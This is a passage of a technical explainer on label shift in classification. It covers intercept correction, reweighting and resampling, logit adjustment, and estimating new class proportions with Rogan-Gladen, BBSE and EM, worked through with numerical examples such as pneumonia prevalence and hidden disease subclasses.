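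Correcting the intercept can greatly reduce the data a researcher needs to collect. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset of 303,814 entries, one per pair of countries per year, with the pair at war in 1,042 of them. A researcher could keep all the war entries and a random 1% of the rest, about 4,070 entries, then subtract log 100, or about 4.6, from the fitted intercept to correct for the sampling.

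King and Zeng warn that ordinary logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events even with thousands of observations, so the corrected intercept needs a further adjustment in samples of that size. They also warn that the sampling must depend on the class alone. A researcher who takes liver cancer patients from a local hospital and healthy people from the whole country repeats the mistake of the blood-test startup in the first section, because the two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care.

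### When the model has the wrong shape

If the true log-odds aren't a weighted sum of the inputs, the slopes depend on the class mix as well. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, illustrate this with an invented disease. Half the population eats oatmeal, and 10% has a family history of the disease, independently of diet. The true log-odds of disease are:

| | No family history | Family history |
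|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal | −5 | −4 |
| Oatmeal | −10 | −1 |

Oatmeal lowers the risk of disease for most people but raises it for those with a family history. A logistic regression with one slope for oatmeal and one for family history can't represent both effects. The oatmeal slope is 1.4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, so eating oatmeal multiplies the predicted odds of disease by about 4. When the model is fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls, the slope is −0.83, and eating oatmeal cuts the predicted odds by more than half.

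The sign changes because logistic regression is fitted to match probabilities, and a given change in log-odds moves a probability most when it is near 50%. In the whole population, people without a family history have a risk below 1% whether or not they eat oatmeal, so the difference between eaters and non-eaters in this group has little influence on the fit. Balancing the classes raises the non-eaters' risk to about a quarter while the eaters' risk stays below 1%, and this difference is large enough to affect the fit substantially.

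Correcting the intercept leaves any error in the slope unchanged. A model trained on the balanced data, with its outputs corrected for the general population, would rank oatmeal eaters with a family history below other people with a family history, even though these oatmeal eaters are by far the group at greatest risk. A model fitted to the population's own class mix would rank them first. Its estimate of oatmeal's effect on everyone else would be wrong, but their risk is low anyway.

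*The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples* (1989) argues that researchers should not analyse samples chosen by outcome as if they were random unless they believe the logistic model is correct. The paper recommends weighting the observations instead, which estimates the best predictor within the model even if the model is wrong. Fithian and Hastie think some misspecification is unavoidable in practice. With 1,000 features there are 500,500 possible quadratic terms, and a model with all of them would still lack the cubic ones.

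This matters more the worse the model fits. The oatmeal example was chosen to be extreme. Its effect reverses between two groups, and the model can't represent the reversal. If the model is nearly right, the slopes will be nearly the same under any mix.

### Correcting outputs, reweighting or resampling

A team that knows the target priors before training can use them in the training itself. It multiplies the loss on each source example by the weight of its class, so that the average loss on the source estimates the average loss on the target:

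Σ q(y) · p(x|y) · loss(x,y) = Σ w(y) · p(y) · p(x|y) · loss(x,y)

Both sums run over all inputs and classes. This method is called importance weighting. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, present it for covariate shift, where the weight is q(x)/p(x) instead. For any fixed classifier, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the target loss. With enough data, the classifier that minimises this average approaches the best in its family for the target. Class weights are much easier to obtain than ratios of input densities because there is only one per class.

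Reweighting has the drawback of increasing variance. Suppose 100 of 10,000 source examples are positive, but half of the target cases are. Each positive then gets a weight of 50 and each negative a weight of about 0.5, so the 100 positives carry as much total weight as the 9,900 negatives, and a few unusual positives can change the fitted model considerably. Lu and colleagues describe a compromise for covariate shift that raises the weights to a power below one, which makes the fit more stable but adds some bias.

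Resampling duplicates or deletes training examples, instead of weighting them, until the classes have the target proportions. Deleting examples discards information, and duplicating them can lead a model to memorise the copies. Elkan notes that resampling must not change the distribution within each class. Random deletion preserves it on average. Popular methods that create new examples by interpolating between existing ones generally don't, so the label-shift formulas are no longer exact for a model trained on their output.

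Resampling can also account for misclassification costs. Suppose a team wants to flag every case with a posterior above 10%, but its algorithm always uses a 50% threshold. By Elkan's formula, the team should keep one in nine negatives in the training data. But Elkan recommends training on the original data and then applying the costs to the estimated probabilities. Rebalancing has little effect on a Bayesian classifier that models each class separately, because it changes only the estimated prior. For decision trees, he proves that class proportions don't affect the choice of splits under one family of splitting criteria, and he expects the effect to be small under the others. Pruning is much more sensitive to class proportions, and if one class is rare, a standard algorithm may prune the tree to a single node that always predicts the common class.

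If the model family contains the true posterior and there is plenty of data, all three remedies lead to the same classifier. Correcting the outputs is then the most convenient, because one trained model can be used in clinics with different prevalences. If the family doesn't contain the true posterior, reweighting is better in principle because it prioritizes accuracy where target cases are concentrated, but it requires training a new model for each target.

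Fithian and Hastie developed a resampling method that saves computation on large datasets with rare positives while avoiding the problem with the slopes. A rough first model predicts every example, and the method keeps each example with a probability equal to the size of its prediction error, so it drops most of the examples that the first model predicts well. The sampling depends on the input as well as the class, but the sampling probabilities are known, so the method can correct for both. If the first model is consistent, the final one is too, even when the logistic model is wrong.

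The source prior in the formula is the class mix that the model effectively learned from, after any weighting or resampling. For example, if the training weights made two classes equal, the source prior is 50%, whatever the raw data contained. A model already weighted to the target proportions needs no correction, and applying one would adjust for the same shift twice.

### Large neural networks

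Class weights affect a fitted model through the errors it can't avoid. A simple model has to accept some errors in one class to reduce those in another, and the weights determine how it balances the two. Lu and colleagues note that a network with enough parameters can fit any training data, even with random labels. If its loss is close to zero on every training example, multiplying some of those losses by 50 and others by 0.5 leaves them all close to zero. The network is therefore an almost equally good solution with and without the weights.

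This argument applies only to the end point of training. Weights can still matter if training stops early, or if a penalty on large parameters prevents a perfect fit, because there are then still errors to trade off against each other. Weights can also influence which of the many near-perfect solutions training reaches.

Correcting the outputs avoids this difficulty, but it requires calibrated probabilities. A network with almost no training loss gives its training cases probabilities close to 0 or 1, whatever the true posteriors are. If it is equally confident on new cases, its corrected probabilities on the target dataset will be overconfident too. The team should therefore check calibration on source cases that the network hasn't seen, and recalibrate if necessary, before applying the class weights.

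### Logit adjustment

Neural-network researchers often call the same correction "logit adjustment". A network with several classes usually computes a raw score, or logit, z(y) for each class, then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding log w(y) to each logit multiplies its exponential by w(y), so the new probabilities equal those from the correction formula. Alsulaimawi credits Menon and colleagues with showing that this gives the optimal classifier under label shift, and notes that with two classes it is equivalent to moving the threshold.

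This correction is often used when a few classes are frequent in the training data and many are rare. If the user wants a classifier that treats all classes as equally common, the target priors are equal, and the adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each class's source frequency from its logit.

The adjustment can also be made inside the training loss. The network adds log p(y) to its logits during training and omits it at prediction time, so its raw scores reflect what distinguishes the classes apart from their frequency. Fithian and Hastie point out that, in logistic regression, subtracting the sampling constant after the fit gives the same result as including it as a fixed offset during the fit. With a flexible network, the two methods can give different results in practice because training follows different paths.

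Every version of the correction depends on the target prior being right. If the clinic assumes a prevalence of 2% when it is really 1%, a patient at x = 2 gets a corrected probability of 13% instead of 7%. Patients are still ranked in the same order, but all their corrected probabilities are too high.

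## How can the new class proportions be estimated without labels?

Often nobody knows the new class proportions. A clinic, for example, starts treating this winter's patients before it knows how many have pneumonia. If the class-conditional distributions match, the clinic can still estimate the prevalence from the classifier's outputs on those patients. It also needs labelled source cases held out from training to measure the classifier's error rates, because rates measured on the training cases are usually too low.

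### Two classes

The flagged cases are a mixture of true positives and false alarms. With π for the target prevalence,

share flagged = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

Under label shift, the true and false positive rates are the same on the target as on the source, so the clinic can measure them on its labelled source cases. It can observe the share flagged directly. That leaves one unknown:

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

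This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Its denominator is Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that carries no information. The formula is the same whether the classifier is a blood test, a neural network or a language-model judge.

In the bell-curve example, the rule "flag if x is above 1" flags 16.55% of target cases. Subtracting the false positive rate of 15.87% and dividing by J (68.27%) gives 1%, the true prevalence. The uncorrected flagged share would overestimate the prevalence more than sixteenfold.

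The correction can also raise the estimate. The pneumonia detector in the first section flagged about 0.1% of patients before the winter and 5% in January. Suppose it finds half of all pneumonia cases and falsely flags 0.05% of other patients. These rates are consistent with a prevalence of 0.1% before the winter. The January prevalence is then (5 − 0.05)/(50 − 0.05), or 9.9%, about twice the share flagged.

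### How precise is the estimate?

If the clinic observes m target cases and flags a share a of them, that share has a variance of a(1 − a)/m. The estimator divides by J, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1/J points in the prevalence. Variance is measured in squared units, so it grows by 1/J²:

variance of estimated π = a(1 − a) / (m · J²)

With 10,000 unlabelled target cases in the bell-curve example, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points. It would be 0.10 points if doctors labelled all of them, so the unlabelled cases are about as informative as 330 labelled ones. With a weaker classifier that flags 60% of positives and 40% of negatives, J is 0.2 and the standard error is 2.5 points, which is too large to usefully estimate a prevalence of 1%.

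The estimate can also fall below zero. With 1,000 target cases, the standard error in the bell-curve example is 1.7 points, and the estimate is negative in about 28% of samples.

These figures hold only if the clinic knows the classifier's error rates exactly. If it measured them on 500 positives and 500 negatives from the source, the standard error for 10,000 target cases rises from 0.54 to 2.4 points, and collecting more unlabelled cases barely reduces it. Nearly all of the added error comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, because 99% of the target cases are negative. When positives are rare, most of the source cases the clinic labels should be negatives.

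The cut-off with the largest J is not always the best for estimating prevalence. J peaks at a cut-off of 1 and falls to 0.48 at a cut-off of 2, but the higher cut-off flags only 2.8% of target cases, so the flagged share varies less from sample to sample. If the error rates are known, raising the cut-off from 1 to 2 reduces the standard error of the prevalence estimate from 0.54 to 0.34 percentage points.

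### Several classes

With more classes, there is one equation for each predicted class. Suppose a classifier distinguishes pneumonia, bronchitis and neither, and makes the following predictions (the numbers are invented):

| Prediction | Pneumonia patients | Bronchitis patients | Patients with neither | All target patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 70% | 20% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Bronchitis | 20% | 60% | 10% | 23% |
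| Neither | 10% | 20% | 85% | 49.5% |

The clinic measures the first three columns on source data and the last on the target. In each row, the last entry equals the average of the other three, weighted by the unknown target priors. Solving these equations gives 30% pneumonia, 20% bronchitis and 50% neither.

Lipton and colleagues call this method Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) because it uses only the classifier's predictions. After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published an antecedent of the estimator in 1966. They write the equations in terms of the class weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y):

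q(prediction i) = Σ p(prediction i, class j) · w(j)

where the sum runs over the classes j. The joint probabilities on the right form the confusion matrix, and inverting it gives the weights. The clinic can then correct the classifier's posteriors as in the previous section, or retrain the classifier with these weights. Sampling noise can make a weight negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero.

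The method assumes that the class-conditional distributions match, that every class in the target occurs in the source, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The classifier does not have to be accurate, unbiased or calibrated. In the two-class case, a classifier that is always wrong has J = −1 and works as well for this purpose as a perfect one.

Lipton and colleagues say that the matrix is invertible in the typical case where the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for members of any other class. This condition guarantees invertibility with two or three classes, but not with four. Suppose a classifier is right 45% of the time for every class. It confuses class 1 with class 2, and class 3 with class 4, 5% of the time in each direction, and predicts each of the remaining two classes 25% of the time. Each class then makes up 25% of the predictions whether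 the target is split evenly between classes 1 and 2 or between classes 3 and 4, so the matrix is not invertible. It is therefore safer to check the matrix itself, which requires only source data.

A matrix can also be invertible but close to singular. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated weights by a constant times

(1/σ²) · [‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m]

where n is the number of labelled source cases, m the number of unlabelled target cases, k the number of classes, and σ the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. The singular value measures how much the matrix shrinks differences in class weights in the direction where it shrinks them most. In the bell-curve example it is J/2, so 1/σ² plays the role of 1/J². For a perfect classifier it equals the smallest source prior, and for one that cannot tell certain classes apart it is zero. They suggest choosing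 the classifier with the largest σ.

The factor ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, is large when a class that was rare in the source becomes common in the target. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of examples from each class if the future proportions are unknown.

They tested BBSE on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network on half of the training data, measured its confusion matrix on the other half, and resampled the test images to change the class proportions. As the amount of data grew, BBSE's error fell faster than that of kernel mean matching, which compares the distributions of the images. They could run kernel mean matching on only about 8,000 examples, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. Resampling images by class guarantees label shift, so the experiment tests BBSE's estimates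 but not whether real data satisfy the label shift assumption.

If the class proportions haven't changed, correcting for an estimated shift only adds noise. Lipton and colleagues therefore suggest first testing whether the distribution of predictions has changed. Under their three assumptions, this distribution changes if and only if the class proportions do.

### When different proportions fit the same data

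Suppose the clinic records only whether a patient coughs, and 80% of pneumonia patients cough, as do 60% of bronchitis patients and 10% of the rest. If 24% of target patients cough, the target population could have 20% pneumonia and no bronchitis, 28% bronchitis and no pneumonia, or many mixtures in between. Data from more patients wouldn't help, because all of these mixtures would produce the same share of coughing patients.

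In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues give the general condition, which is that the class-conditional distributions must be linearly independent. This means that no weighted sum of them equals zero unless every weight is zero. Two distributions only need to differ, but with three, it must also be true that none is a weighted average of the other two. The example here fails this condition because the cough rate among bronchitis patients is a weighted average of the rates in the other two classes.

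Whether the confusion matrix is invertible depends on which classifier output it is built from. If a classifier never predicts bronchitis, the matrix has a row of zeros and can't be inverted, even if the probability the classifier gives to bronchitis varies usefully between patients. Lipton and colleagues suggest replacing each prediction with the full list of probabilities, which gives a "soft" confusion matrix that may be invertible. The user can also merge the classes that the classifier can't separate and estimate their combined share.

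### Maximum likelihood

Averaging a classifier's probabilities estimates the prevalence poorly, even though they contain more information than its yes-or-no decisions. In the bell-curve example, the average source posterior over the target cases is 23%, because each posterior is still calculated as if half of all cases were positive. Tasche (2013), in *The Law of Total Odds*, proves that the error of this average is at most the change in prevalence, and at least that change multiplied by the overlap between the two class densities. Here the change is 49 points and the overlap is 31.7%, so the error must be at least 15.5 points, and the actual error is 22 points.

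Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker instead look for the priors under which the target inputs are most probable. Each target input has probability Σ q(y) · p(x|y). By Bayes' rule, this equals p(x) times Σ w(y) · p(y|x), and p(x) doesn't depend on the target priors. The task is therefore to choose the priors that maximise

Σ log [ Σ w(y) · p(y|x) ]

where the outer sum runs over the target cases and the inner one over the classes. This needs only the classifier's posteriors and the source priors, so nobody has to model what an X-ray of each class looks like.

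Saerens and colleagues find the maximum with expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between two steps:

1. Start with the source priors as the estimate of the target priors.
2. Correct every target case's posterior as if the current estimate were right.
3. Average the corrected posteriors over all target cases, and take the result as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

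In the clinic where cough is the only symptom, the source prevalence is 1%. If 24% of the target patients cough, the source posteriors are 7.5% for patients who cough and 0.2% for the rest, and their average over the target patients is 2.0%. Using 2.0% as the new prior raises the posteriors to 13.8% and 0.4%, which average 3.7%. The next rounds give 6.2%, 9.4% and 12.6%, and the estimate converges to 20%. At a prior of 20%, the posteriors are 66.7% and 5.3%, which average 20% again. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the same answer, (24 − 10)/(80 − 10), because a single yes-or-no input contains no information beyond what the formula uses.

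Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that the objective is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a merely local maximum and any standard optimiser can replace it. Tasche shows that with two classes, solving a single equation is enough.

He also shows that this equation doesn't always have a solution strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if the average likelihood ratio p(x|1)/p(x|0) over the target cases is 1 or less, the likelihood is highest at a prevalence of zero. He suggests treating a missing solution as possible evidence that the source and target are incompatible. A solution can also be missing by chance in a small sample with few positives.

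### Why calibration matters

EM treats the classifier's probabilities as true source posteriors. Suppose that, in the bell-curve example, a classifier gives a 95% chance of being positive when x is above 1 and 5% otherwise, while the correct figures are 84% and 16%. On the source, its average output is 50%, which matches the true prevalence, so EM correctly estimates no change. On the target, 16.55% of cases have x above 1, and EM estimates a prevalence of (16.55 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 12.8%, instead of 1%, because it attributes too few of those cases to false positives. BBSE would return 1%, because it uses measured error rates instead of the classifier's probabilities.

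Garg and colleagues derive an error for this kind of classifier that is proportional to both the calibration error and the size of the shift. Miscalibration therefore adds the most error when the shift is large, which is when correction is most needed.

Alexandari and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained ten networks, drew new class proportions at random, and ran ten trials for each network. They compared EM with several versions of BBSE, and tried four ways of recalibrating the networks. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number, which makes it less confident overall. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant for each class. With severe shifts and samples of 8,000, the median squared errors of the estimated class weights, without recalibration and with these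 two methods, were:

| Recalibration | Soft BBSE | EM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00092 | 0.00795 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00091 | 0.00693 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.00104 | 0.00022 |

EM's error was almost nine times BBSE's without recalibration, but about a fifth of BBSE's after recalibration with bias correction. Temperature scaling alone hardly helped, because its outputs could still overstate one class and understate another on average, and EM is sensitive to such errors.

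On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, EM had half the error of a regularised version of BBSE under severe shifts, but a somewhat larger error under mild shifts with the largest samples (0.088 against 0.073). The regularised version pulls the weights towards 1, which helps under mild shifts because the true weights are close to 1. Recalibration uses up data, and it did not always help EM. On photographs of retinas, with 500 cases and the share of healthy eyes reduced from 73% to 50%, EM had a median error of 0.40 with bias-corrected recalibration and 0.35 with no recalibration.

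Alexandari and colleagues also found that the choice of source priors matters. They set these priors to the average of the classifier's recalibrated outputs on held-out source data, rather than to the observed class frequencies. With enough data, this ensures that EM estimates no shift when there is none.

### What the two methods have in common

Garg and colleagues show that BBSE and EM solve versions of the same problem. Let z be anything computed from the input, such as a predicted class or a list of probabilities. Its distribution within each class is the same on the source and the target, so

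q(z) = Σ w(y) · p(z, y)

Both methods look for weights that make the two sides agree. BBSE uses the predicted class as z and solves the equations directly. EM uses the list of calibrated probabilities as z and minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the right side is from the left. If the classifier is calibrated, both methods need its soft confusion matrix to be invertible.

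Calibrated EM is usually more accurate either because it uses a finer z or because it matches the two sides better. To find out which, Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on the predicted classes alone, taking the probabilities from the confusion matrix. It performed about as well as BBSE, so calibrated EM's advantage comes from the finer z.

They tested the methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two bell curves, drawing 100 datasets for each setting. Maximum likelihood, with its finer z, had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the alternatives, depending on the size of the shift. When they binned the true posteriors for the bell-curve data, the error fell as the number of bins grew. They warn that with real classifiers, too many bins could cause overfitting and worsen calibration.

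Their bell curves are the same distance apart as those in the example here, and some of their tests also use a balanced source and a target with 1% positives. The large-sample standard errors for 10,000 target cases show how much information each method discards, assuming the class-conditional distributions are known exactly:

| Data used to estimate the prevalence | Standard error, in percentage points |
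|---|---|
| True labels | 0.10 |
| Exact values of x, by maximum likelihood | 0.25 |
| Whether x is above 2 | 0.34 |
| Whether x is above 1 | 0.54 |

Maximum likelihood needs less than a quarter as many cases as counting those above 1 does for the same precision. A team with plenty of source data to recalibrate its classifier should normally use maximum likelihood. BBSE is safer when the team can't trust the classifier's probabilities or sees only the predicted classes.

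### How much data is needed

Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, study how quickly the best possible method's worst-case performance improves with more data. They measure a two-class classifier by its excess risk, which is its error rate on the target minus the lowest achievable error rate.

The excess risk has two causes. The classifier must learn the two class-conditional distributions from labelled source data, which becomes very slow as the number of input features grows. It must also learn the target prior from unlabelled target data, and the squared error of that estimate falls in inverse proportion to the number of cases, regardless of the number of features. The excess risk shrinks at the slower of the two rates.

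Most of the error usually comes from learning the class-conditional distributions. With four inputs and densities that have bounded slopes, for example, a million labelled source cases leave an error of the same order as only 100 unlabelled target cases, ignoring constants. Labels on the target cases would help in learning these distributions only by adding to the source data, and each labelled target case would be as useful as a labelled source case, since the distributions are the same in both datasets.

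Maity and colleagues prove that a classifier reweighted with BBSE achieves the best possible rate of convergence. Maximum likelihood can still have an advantage because rates omit constant factors, and a factor of four in sample size matters to a clinic that has to collect the data. The proof assumes that neither class is vanishingly rare and that the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible.

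### Updating the estimate one case at a time

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) replaces EM's repeated averaging with a single pass through the less confident predictions. Its method, LEIP, first accepts the classifier's most confident predictions and counts how many fall in each class. It then goes through the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence. For each one, it corrects the posterior with the current class counts, assigns the case to its most probable class, and adds it to that class's count. Finally, it corrects the posteriors of all the cases with the resulting proportions and counts the cases in each class again.

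Zhang and colleagues report that LEIP consistently outperformed EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10 across several kinds of recalibration and intensities of shift. LEIP uses only the most probable class for each case, so it tolerates some errors in the probabilities that would make EM less accurate.

However, it assumes that the classifier is accurate and highly confident about most cases. When classes overlap, assigning each case to its most probable class and counting the results gives a biased estimate, even if the prior is right. In the bell-curve example, the lowest-error rule for a prevalence of 1% flags only 0.15% of target cases, so counting the flagged cases would underestimate the prevalence. Modern networks separate the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 well, so good results on those datasets don't show that the method would work for a disease with ambiguous symptoms.

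### Bayesian and online estimates

With few target cases or many classes, maximum likelihood can give erratic estimates, including zeros for classes that are merely rare. A Bayesian method adds a prior over the class proportions, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter α for each class. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) builds on a version in which each round of EM adds α − 1 imaginary cases to the count for each class. If α is 11 for both classes and the corrected posteriors of 1,000 patients add up to 10 positives, that round's estimate is 20/1,020, or 2.0%, instead of 1%. A poor choice of α can therefore distort the estimate for a rare class. Hu and Barria's method adjusts the α values along with the class proportions instead of fixing them in advance.

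They also developed an online version for streams of data. It replaces the average over all target cases with a running estimate that it updates after each new case, so the computation needed for each update doesn't grow with the number of past cases. They tested both versions on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some classes were much rarer than others in training, and the researchers created label shift by changing the proportions for testing. In the best cases, the full version reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and estimated proportions by 40% compared with the best existing methods, and the online version reduced it by 12%.

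Hu and Barria find that an online estimate that converges faster is less precise. Lipton and colleagues describe the same trade-off for an estimate based on the most recent cases. In the bell-curve example, BBSE on the latest 1,000 cases has a standard error of 1.7 points, which is too large to detect a rise in prevalence from 1% to 2%. On the latest 100,000 cases the standard error is 0.17 points, but the outbreak might be over before the clinic has seen that many patients.

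### Predicting accuracy without labels

An estimate of the class proportions also makes it possible to predict how accurate the classifier is on the target. The share of each class that the classifier gets right carries over from the source, so only the class priors need estimating:

target accuracy = Σ q(y) · (share of class y classified correctly on the source)

Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy can't fall below the share for the class that the classifier handles worst, whatever the new proportions are.

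For example, the rule "flag if x is above 2" is 73.9% accurate on the balanced source. It flags 2.75% of the target cases, which gives an estimated prevalence of 1% and a predicted accuracy of 97.2%. With 10,000 target cases, the standard error of the prevalence is 0.34 points, and an error of that size changes the predicted accuracy by only 0.16 points.

Precision is much harder to predict. It equals the estimated prevalence times the true positive rate, divided by the share flagged, which here gives 18%. Lowering or raising the estimated prevalence by one standard error changes the predicted precision to about 12% or 24%. A clinic that needs to tell patients what a positive result means would do better to follow up a few hundred flagged patients and count how many have the disease.

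## When do class-conditional distributions stay fixed, and can this be checked?

All the corrections so far assume that the inputs within each class have the same distribution in the source and the target. In 2005 the journal *Machine Learning* published an exchange about how often this is true. The dispute began over ROC curves, which many researchers recommended because they stay the same when class proportions change.

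### The golfer and the light-bulb factory

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argue that it is unreasonable to expect class-conditional distributions to stay fixed when the inputs cause the class, or when a class contains causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies may change at different rates.

Their example of the first situation is a golfer who plays exactly when the conditions are pleasant and she has no prior commitments. Suppose that a classifier sees only the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day. It never misses a day of golf, but it raises a false alarm on every day that is pleasant but busy. With invented numbers, and with weather and commitments independent of each other:

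| | Pleasant days | Free days | Days with golf | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| The weather improves | 90% | 50% | 45% | 82% |
| The golfer has fewer commitments | 50% | 90% | 45% | 9% |

The share of golfing days rises from 25% to 45% in both cases, but the false positive rate more than doubles in one and falls by almost three quarters in the other. So knowing the new class proportions doesn't help predict the false positive rate. A classifier that used both inputs would make no errors in any of the three rows, because the inputs together determine the class.

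Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accept that error rates are unlikely to stay fixed when the inputs cause the class, but reply that in many other problems the class causes the inputs. When an infection spreads, more people have a fever and a cough, but unless the organism mutates, infected people should have the same symptoms as before. Their other example is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with a hot vapour. As the heating elements age, they more often fail to heat the vapour properly, so more tubes have an uneven coating, but the defect looks the same and gives the same test readings.

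In these examples, the process that produces one class becomes more active, which has the same effect as sampling more cases from that class. Fawcett and Flach think it is impossible to say which kind of problem is more common in machine learning.

### Causal direction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) bases the same distinction on the general assumption that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If one changes, there is then no reason to expect the other to change.

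If the class causes the inputs, the mechanism is p(x|y) and the distribution of the cause is p(y). A change in p(y) alone is label shift. If the inputs cause the class, the mechanism is p(y|x), and a change in p(x) alone is covariate shift. The golfer is an example of covariate shift, because her rule for when to play never changes.

Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting a cause from its effect "anticausal" and consider it ubiquitous in machine learning. A handwritten-digit classifier, for example, uses an image to predict the digit the writer intended, and that intention caused the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that classifiers "more often seemed to solve anticausal problems". This suggests that Webb and Ting's first objection applies to a minority of classifiers, though the report is an impression rather than a count.

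The principle also implies that if the inputs cause the class, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x). Extra unlabelled inputs from the same population then shouldn't improve a classifier, though they can in anticausal problems, where the class causes the inputs. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that a meta-analysis of published benchmarks corroborated this prediction. This is only indirect evidence for label shift, since those benchmarks didn't test whether p(x|y) stays the same across populations.

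The argument also assumes that nothing else influences both the class and the inputs. Suppose smokers are more likely to get pneumonia, and also more likely to cough whether or not they have it. A clinic that takes on more smokers will have a higher prevalence of pneumonia and more coughing within each class. Lipton and colleagues point out that when an unobserved variable affects both the class and the inputs, neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly, although label shift may still be a good approximation.

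### Hidden subclasses

Webb and Ting's second objection applies even when the class causes the inputs, and Fawcett and Flach concede it. Their example is the detection of fraud on mobile phone accounts. Legitimate users include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and there may also be several kinds of fraudster. If one kind grows faster than the others in its class, the distribution of inputs within that class changes, even though nobody has changed how they use their phone.

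The distribution of inputs within a class is the average of the distributions within its subclasses, weighted by each subclass's share of the class. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clinic's pneumonia patients have either a typical form, in which 90% of patients cough, or an atypical form, in which 50% do. If three quarters have the typical form, the cough rate in the class is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, or 80%.

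| | Typical form | Atypical form | All pneumonia | Pneumonia patients who cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.75% of patients | 0.25% of patients | 1% | 80% |
| Both forms triple | 2.25% | 0.75% | 3% | 80% |
| Only the atypical form spreads | 0.75% | 2.25% | 3% | 60% |

In the last row, each form of the disease causes the same symptoms as before, but a cough's sensitivity for pneumonia has fallen from 80% to 60%. If 10% of patients without pneumonia still cough, 11.5% of all patients do. A clinic that assumes a sensitivity of 80% would then estimate a prevalence of (11.5 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 2.1%, instead of the true 3%.

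Uneven growth among subclasses does no harm if they all produce the same distribution of inputs. It does the most harm when the classifier performs much worse on one subclass than another. A team with subclass labels can measure the classifier's sensitivity on each subclass before the mix changes, to see how much a change could matter.

### Do sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence in medicine?

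Diseases cause symptoms, so Fawcett and Flach's reply should apply to most medical tests. Doctors have measured the accuracy of the same tests in many populations, so we can check whether error rates stay fixed.

Class-conditional distributions often differ between populations. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every one-point increase in prevalence. The estimated change in sensitivity or specificity between the lowest- and highest-prevalence populations in a single meta-analysis ranged from 0 to 40 points. The lack of a significant association in the other two thirds is weak evidence of stability, since some of these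 meta-analyses contained as few as ten studies.

A later and much larger dataset of 6,909 studies shows the same fall in specificity, and also a rise in sensitivity. The odds of detecting a sick patient were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis as in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of clearing a healthy patient were 0.47 times as high. These ratios imply that a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence.

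Prevalence can't cause these differences directly, because each rate is computed within one class. Something else must vary with prevalence, and there are several candidates.

Referral can change the class-conditional distributions even when the disease causes the symptoms. Suppose the clinic from the first section, where 1% of patients have pneumonia, starts to turn away half of the patients who don't cough. Among the patients it still sees, the prevalence rises to 1.6%. The share who cough rises from 80% to 89% among patients with pneumonia and from 10% to 18% among the others. Because the clinic selects patients by their symptoms, the result is covariate shift, and a coughing patient still has a 7.5% chance of pneumonia. Schölkopf and colleagues credit Storkey with describing selection effects of this kind, in which the distribution of the cause and the mechanism both appear to change.

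Many diseases are also matters of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for instance, when blood sugar is above a threshold. A test for such a disease might be positive for 5% of people far below the threshold, 30% of those just below, 70% of those just above and 95% of those far above.

| | Far below | Just below | Just above | Far above | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
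| Healthier population | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 76% | 89% |
| Less healthy population | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

In the less healthy population, the sick are sicker on average and therefore easier to detect. More of the healthy are close to the threshold, so the test gives more false positives. These levels of severity act as hidden subclasses, and a general rise in blood sugar inevitably changes their proportions.

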